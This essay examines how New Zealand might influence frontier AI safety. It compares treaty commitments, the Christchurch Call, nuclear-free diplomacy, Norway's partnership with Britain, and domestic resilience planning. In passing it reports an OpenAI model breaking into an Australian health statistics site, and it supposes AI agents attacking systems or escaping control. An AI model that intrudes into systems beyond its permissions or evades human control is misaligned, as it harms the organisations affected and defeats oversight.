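New Zealand can regulate how a supermarket uses facial recognition, but not how a company in San Francisco trains its models. People who want action on catastrophic risk think the country should still try to influence frontier development, usually alongside other countries. Sceptics would wait and adopt whatever larger countries decide.

### Why sceptics would rather follow

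New Zealand has no frontier developer to regulate, so its only threat would be to restrict access to its market. The country has about 0.07% of the world's people and 0.2% of the world's economy, so a developer that disliked a New Zealand rule could withhold its newest model there and lose very little money. New Zealanders would go without the model, which would be just as dangerous as before. If the developer ignored the rule instead, the government would struggle to punish a firm whose staff, computers and bank accounts were overseas.

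New Zealand also has few people who could check a developer's safety claims. To find out whether a model helps with biological weapons, testers need to understand both machine learning and virology, and they need access to the model before its release. Knott summarises MBIE's reason for not building frontier models as the need for scale, and that reason applies almost as well to testing them.

New Zealand would benefit if the United States and China made frontier AI safe, even if it had spent nothing on the effort. If they failed, a few officials in Wellington could do little about it. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told a Security Council meeting in September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain these risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He was calling for cooperation, but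 a finance minister could cite his statement as a reason not to fund AI safety work.

The strength of this argument depends partly on whose lives the government counts. Suppose New Zealand's diplomats improved a treaty enough to cut the chance of human extinction by one in a million. On average, that would save about 8,000 people alive today, about five of them New Zealanders. A government that counted everyone might think this well worth the diplomats' time, but it could easily find a better use for that time if it counted only its own citizens.

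The argument about market size is weaker when countries use the same rules. In the University of Auckland's *New Zealand's Strategy on AI*, law professor Alexandra Andhov replies that global companies already comply with many sets of rules, including privacy laws in Europe and California. But a New Zealand rule that only matched Europe's would put hardly any new pressure on developers, so Andhov's reply is a better argument for regulating AI at home than for hoping to influence it abroad.

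### What New Zealand has signed

In MBIE's *International collaboration and investment*, the government promises to take part in the most important global forums to shape how AI develops. So far New Zealand has joined the broad international statements, in one case a year late, but not those of smaller groups.

| Date | Agreement | Was New Zealand on the list? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No, but it joined on 23 October 2024 |
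| 21 May 2024 | Seoul statement on AI safety science | No |
| 22 May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Yes |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for control of frontier models | Not among the first signatories |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris call on safety and security | Not among the first signatories |

New Zealand did not sign the AI safety commitment at Bletchley Park in Britain because it had no representative there, according to RNZ's *A.I safety commitment signed by 29 countries, NZ not present at summit* (2023). It may have been absent because it had held an election less than three weeks earlier and was still waiting for a new government. In the New Zealand Government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Judith Collins announced the decision to join.

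By joining the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), New Zealand's ministers accepted that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and committed to an agenda that includes tools for safety testing and more expertise within government. They have not since acknowledged all of these commitments, and the national strategy they published less than nine months after joining does not discuss catastrophic risk. Campaigners could use the declaration to hold ministers to account, although it has no deadline and does not mention an institute.

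At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, which led to an international network of AI safety institutes. The UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists Australia and Singapore among the ten countries, but not New Zealand. The next day, New Zealand joined 26 other countries and the EU in the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). According to the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, those governments agreed to develop shared thresholds for when a model's abilities pose severe risks, for instance by helping someone make a chemical weapon.

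Australia agreed to both documents 18 months before it announced a safety institute, so New Zealand's lack of an institute may not be why it wasn't in the smaller group.

Agreement among the large powers then weakened. The United States and Britain refused to sign the statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 (Griffin, 2025, *The AI guardrails schism*). Smaller countries took more of the initiative in 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the prime minister of Norway and the president and prime minister of Finland first among its signatories. It calls for mandatory testing before release, shared reports of serious incidents, and possibly an international institution that would convene countries when a model crosses a capability threshold. Twenty countries and the European Commission had signed by the day of publication,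 including Iceland, Estonia and Latvia, all much smaller than New Zealand. Australia, Singapore and Ireland also signed, so a government that wanted to be a "fast follower" had many examples.

Six governments signed the next agreement in Paris, two days after New Zealand's election. By convention, a caretaker government avoids major new commitments, so New Zealand's absence is weak evidence of its views. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their model evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The repository would be very useful to a country that cannot run its own tests, but New Zealand could read it without signing anything, which supports the sceptics' argument.

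AI Forum New Zealand, an industry body, has made a small contribution to the science as one of about 80 organisations worldwide invited to comment on the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. An eight-person committee, which included Karaitiana Taiuru and Frith Tweedie, the author of Stats NZ's impact assessment toolkit, concentrated on three subjects: the effects of AI on Māori and other indigenous peoples, data governance, and how AI combines with technologies such as robotics. The forum's highlights did not include biological weapons or loss of control.

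That choice reflects what many local experts had wanted since Bletchley. In the Science Media Centre's *AI Safety Summit in the UK* (2023), Collin Bjork objected that the summit's 45-page discussion paper did not contain the word "Indigenous". Giulio Valentino Dalla Riva, a data scientist at the University of Canterbury, was less afraid of "super-human robots" than of governments using surveillance software against dissidents. Andrew Lensen supported the focus on frontier AI, but hoped mainly for international standards that New Zealand could use in its own rules. New Zealand's recognised expertise on indigenous data gives people abroad a reason to listen to it on that subject, but they do not yet have a similar reason to listen to it on frontier risk.

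### What New Zealand could offer

Lensen and colleagues think New Zealand could bring governments and companies together, as it did for the Christchurch Call. The country would work with like-minded governments to persuade AI companies to watermark their models' output, put humans in charge of important uses, report their environmental impact and audit their systems for bias. They cite a survey in which two-thirds of respondents said they would stop using a company's products if its use of AI worried them. But New Zealanders make heavy use of AI tools they say they distrust, which suggests that many would keep using the products anyway.

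Most of these safeguards would do little to prevent a catastrophe, since a model that watermarks all its output could still help someone design a virus. In *Prioritise the greatest risks*, the law professor Alexander Gillespie (2026) argued for a stronger national strategy on global AI risk that puts the worst dangers first. New Zealand could use the same method, bringing companies and governments together, to make different requests. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. These would matter more for catastrophic risk than watermarks and would cost companies little.

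Tom Barraclough of the Brainbox Institute told Manhire that a country with well-organised digital infrastructure could "play an outsized role" in developing technical standards across borders. This is plausible because formal votes at ISO, the international standards body, give each national member one vote. But the people who draft a standard and attend years of meetings have more influence than those who only vote, so New Zealand would have to pay a few specialists to do this for a long time. Standards also affect frontier developers only if large customers or regulators insist on them. Mitchell reported that Kevin Shedlock suggested explainable AI as a subject on which the country could lead.

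A more ambitious idea is for smaller economies to build frontier AI together. Lensen told Tribe that New Zealand should join forces with other "middle powers", as Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had urged at Davos. A memo described by Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to develop competitive frontier models. New Zealand could contribute renewable electricity and a few researchers, and would get some say over how the partners trained the models. The 2025 strategy's cost argument is much weaker against a shared project than against a national one. But another competitive developer might speed up the race that people worry could lead to catastrophe, unless the partners agreed to stricter safety rules than their rivals.

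### The Christchurch Call as a precedent

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two Christchurch mosques and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. The company removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day. Two months later Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. The governments and companies that joined, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter, made voluntary promises to keep terrorist and violent extremist content off the internet.

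The companies then turned an existing industry forum on terrorism into an independent organisation and set up procedures for responding together when an attack video begins to spread. When a gunman streamed an attack on a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut him off within two minutes. Copies still reached other sites, and people viewed one copy more than three million times. The Call probably made companies respond faster and more consistently, but it did not stop the videos from spreading, and public anger might have pushed the companies to do some of this anyway.

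New Zealand had standing because the attack had happened there and Ardern's response had won worldwide respect. Macron added the influence of a much larger country, which chaired the G7 that year. The request was also easy for companies to accept because none of them depended on massacre videos for income.

Those conditions only partly hold for AI. New Zealand has suffered no AI disaster that would make other countries turn to it. An OpenAI model did break into a health statistics site, but the site was Australia's. Norway, Finland and France have already begun to bring countries together. Slowing down or delaying a release would cost frontier developers far more than removing videos cost Facebook.

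Opposition from the US government does not necessarily prevent American companies from making voluntary promises. The government stayed out of the Christchurch Call until 2021, but American companies joined at the start. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris call in November 2026, although the US government did not. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Google or Meta, so the companies most willing to accept limits would be promising restraint without the same commitment from some of their main rivals.

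### The nuclear-free policy as a precedent

From 1984, a Labour government refused to let nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships into New Zealand's ports. The United States would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons, so in 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*. The United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand in 1986, and New Zealand's Parliament passed the ban into law in 1987.

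New Zealand's nuclear-free policy kept nuclear weapons out of the country. It did not make any nuclear power reduce its arsenal, and the Americans took nuclear weapons off their surface ships in the early 1990s mainly because the Cold War was ending. New Zealand later used its reputation to help negotiate the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it. The precedent is therefore strong evidence that a small country can refuse to take part in something dangerous, but only weak evidence that others will then stop.

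New Zealand had standing in the dispute over nuclear ships because it controlled access to ports the Americans wanted to use and was willing to lose American protection rather than grant it. The nearest equivalent for AI is control over data centres. The government could, for example, forbid anyone to train a model above a certain size at the planned Datagrid centre in Southland without outside safety tests. This rule would be easy to enforce because the data centre cannot move abroad, but a developer could still train the same model in Texas.

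Refusing to use frontier models would be a closer parallel to New Zealand's ban on nuclear warships, but much harder to sustain. Few New Zealanders missed the ships, whereas a large share of them use AI, and access over the internet is harder to block than entry to a harbour.

Cassandra Mudgway made a more hopeful comparison, to international agreements limiting nuclear technology. The most important of those worked because the Americans and the Soviets both wanted them. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that China does not oppose UN oversight of AI, but that the United States does not think global controls are needed. Manhire quoted President Trump calling for no guardrail except a strong and smart president. While that remains American policy, moral leadership from New Zealand is unlikely to produce a binding treaty.

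### Norway's approach

Norway may be a better guide than either precedent, since it has about as many people as New Zealand and no leading frontier developer. On 12 November 2026 it signed a letter of intent with Britain. Norway's national hub, AI Norway, will seek to work more closely with Britain's AI Security Institute on testing models and assessing the risks of advanced systems, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026). The UK Government's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing power, defence and international governance.

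This answers part of the sceptics' objection about staff, because Norway hopes to learn from an institute that already has access to models instead of paying for its own full institute. The letter is not binding, and the two governments still have to agree on the details, so it is evidence that a small country can get a hearing but not that it can make AI safer. Norway is also much richer than New Zealand, but New Zealand belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance with the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, so it already shares secrets with two countries that test frontier models.

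### Resilience at home

New Zealand can build resilience without anyone else's agreement, whereas its influence depends on what developers and other governments agree to do. Resilience limits the damage at home when an AI system fails or attacks. The sceptics' argument about free-riding does not apply to resilience, because New Zealanders would benefit from what they paid for and no other country would provide it for them.

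A hospital, for example, might rely on an AI service in California to sort its referrals and summarise patients' records. If the service became unavailable, a resilient hospital would have recent copies of its records, a way to sort referrals by hand and staff who had practised doing it. These preparations would help whether the cause was a broken cable or a cyberattack by a criminal, a foreign government or an out-of-control AI agent. The hospital could therefore justify the expense without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe was.

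In June 2026 New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and its Five Eyes partners asked organisations to prepare for the cyber risks of frontier AI (*Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*). This approach suits a small country because larger partners supply much of the intelligence and local organisations fix their own systems. But each organisation can choose whether to act, and even government agencies responded unevenly to the Algorithm Charter, which was also voluntary.

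Most of Barraclough's advice is also about resilience. He would begin by helping people and businesses understand the tools they use, for example how a chatbot that can reach the internet differs from one that cannot. He also wants someone in government to be accountable for coordinating the national response. He thinks a "Kiwi GPT" is unrealistic, but asks whether New Zealand has enough computers in the country to keep AI running if all its internet cables were cut.

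Besides computers, the country would need models that could run on them without contacting their makers. That probably means downloadable models, which many people worried about catastrophe do not want companies to release. New Zealand could lose access to foreign AI because of politics as well as a broken cable. The Uppsala memo warns that countries which depend on foreign frontier AI are vulnerable to restrictions on service and to suppliers that withhold their best models. Local computing would therefore be a useful backup for hospitals, banks and power companies, but the government would have to decide which of them needed AI in an emergency and which could manage with older software.

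Boyd and Wilson wanted their proposed government unit to work on both resilience and influence, which need some of the same people. An official who understands how AI agents break into computers can help a power company defend itself and can also tell a diplomat which testing rules are worth asking for.

Resilience is most useful against disasters that are temporary or that leave some of the world intact. It would at best delay the harm from an AI system that had escaped control everywhere. People who most fear that outcome have the strongest reason to keep seeking influence over frontier AI, even though New Zealand's chance of changing the outcome is small.
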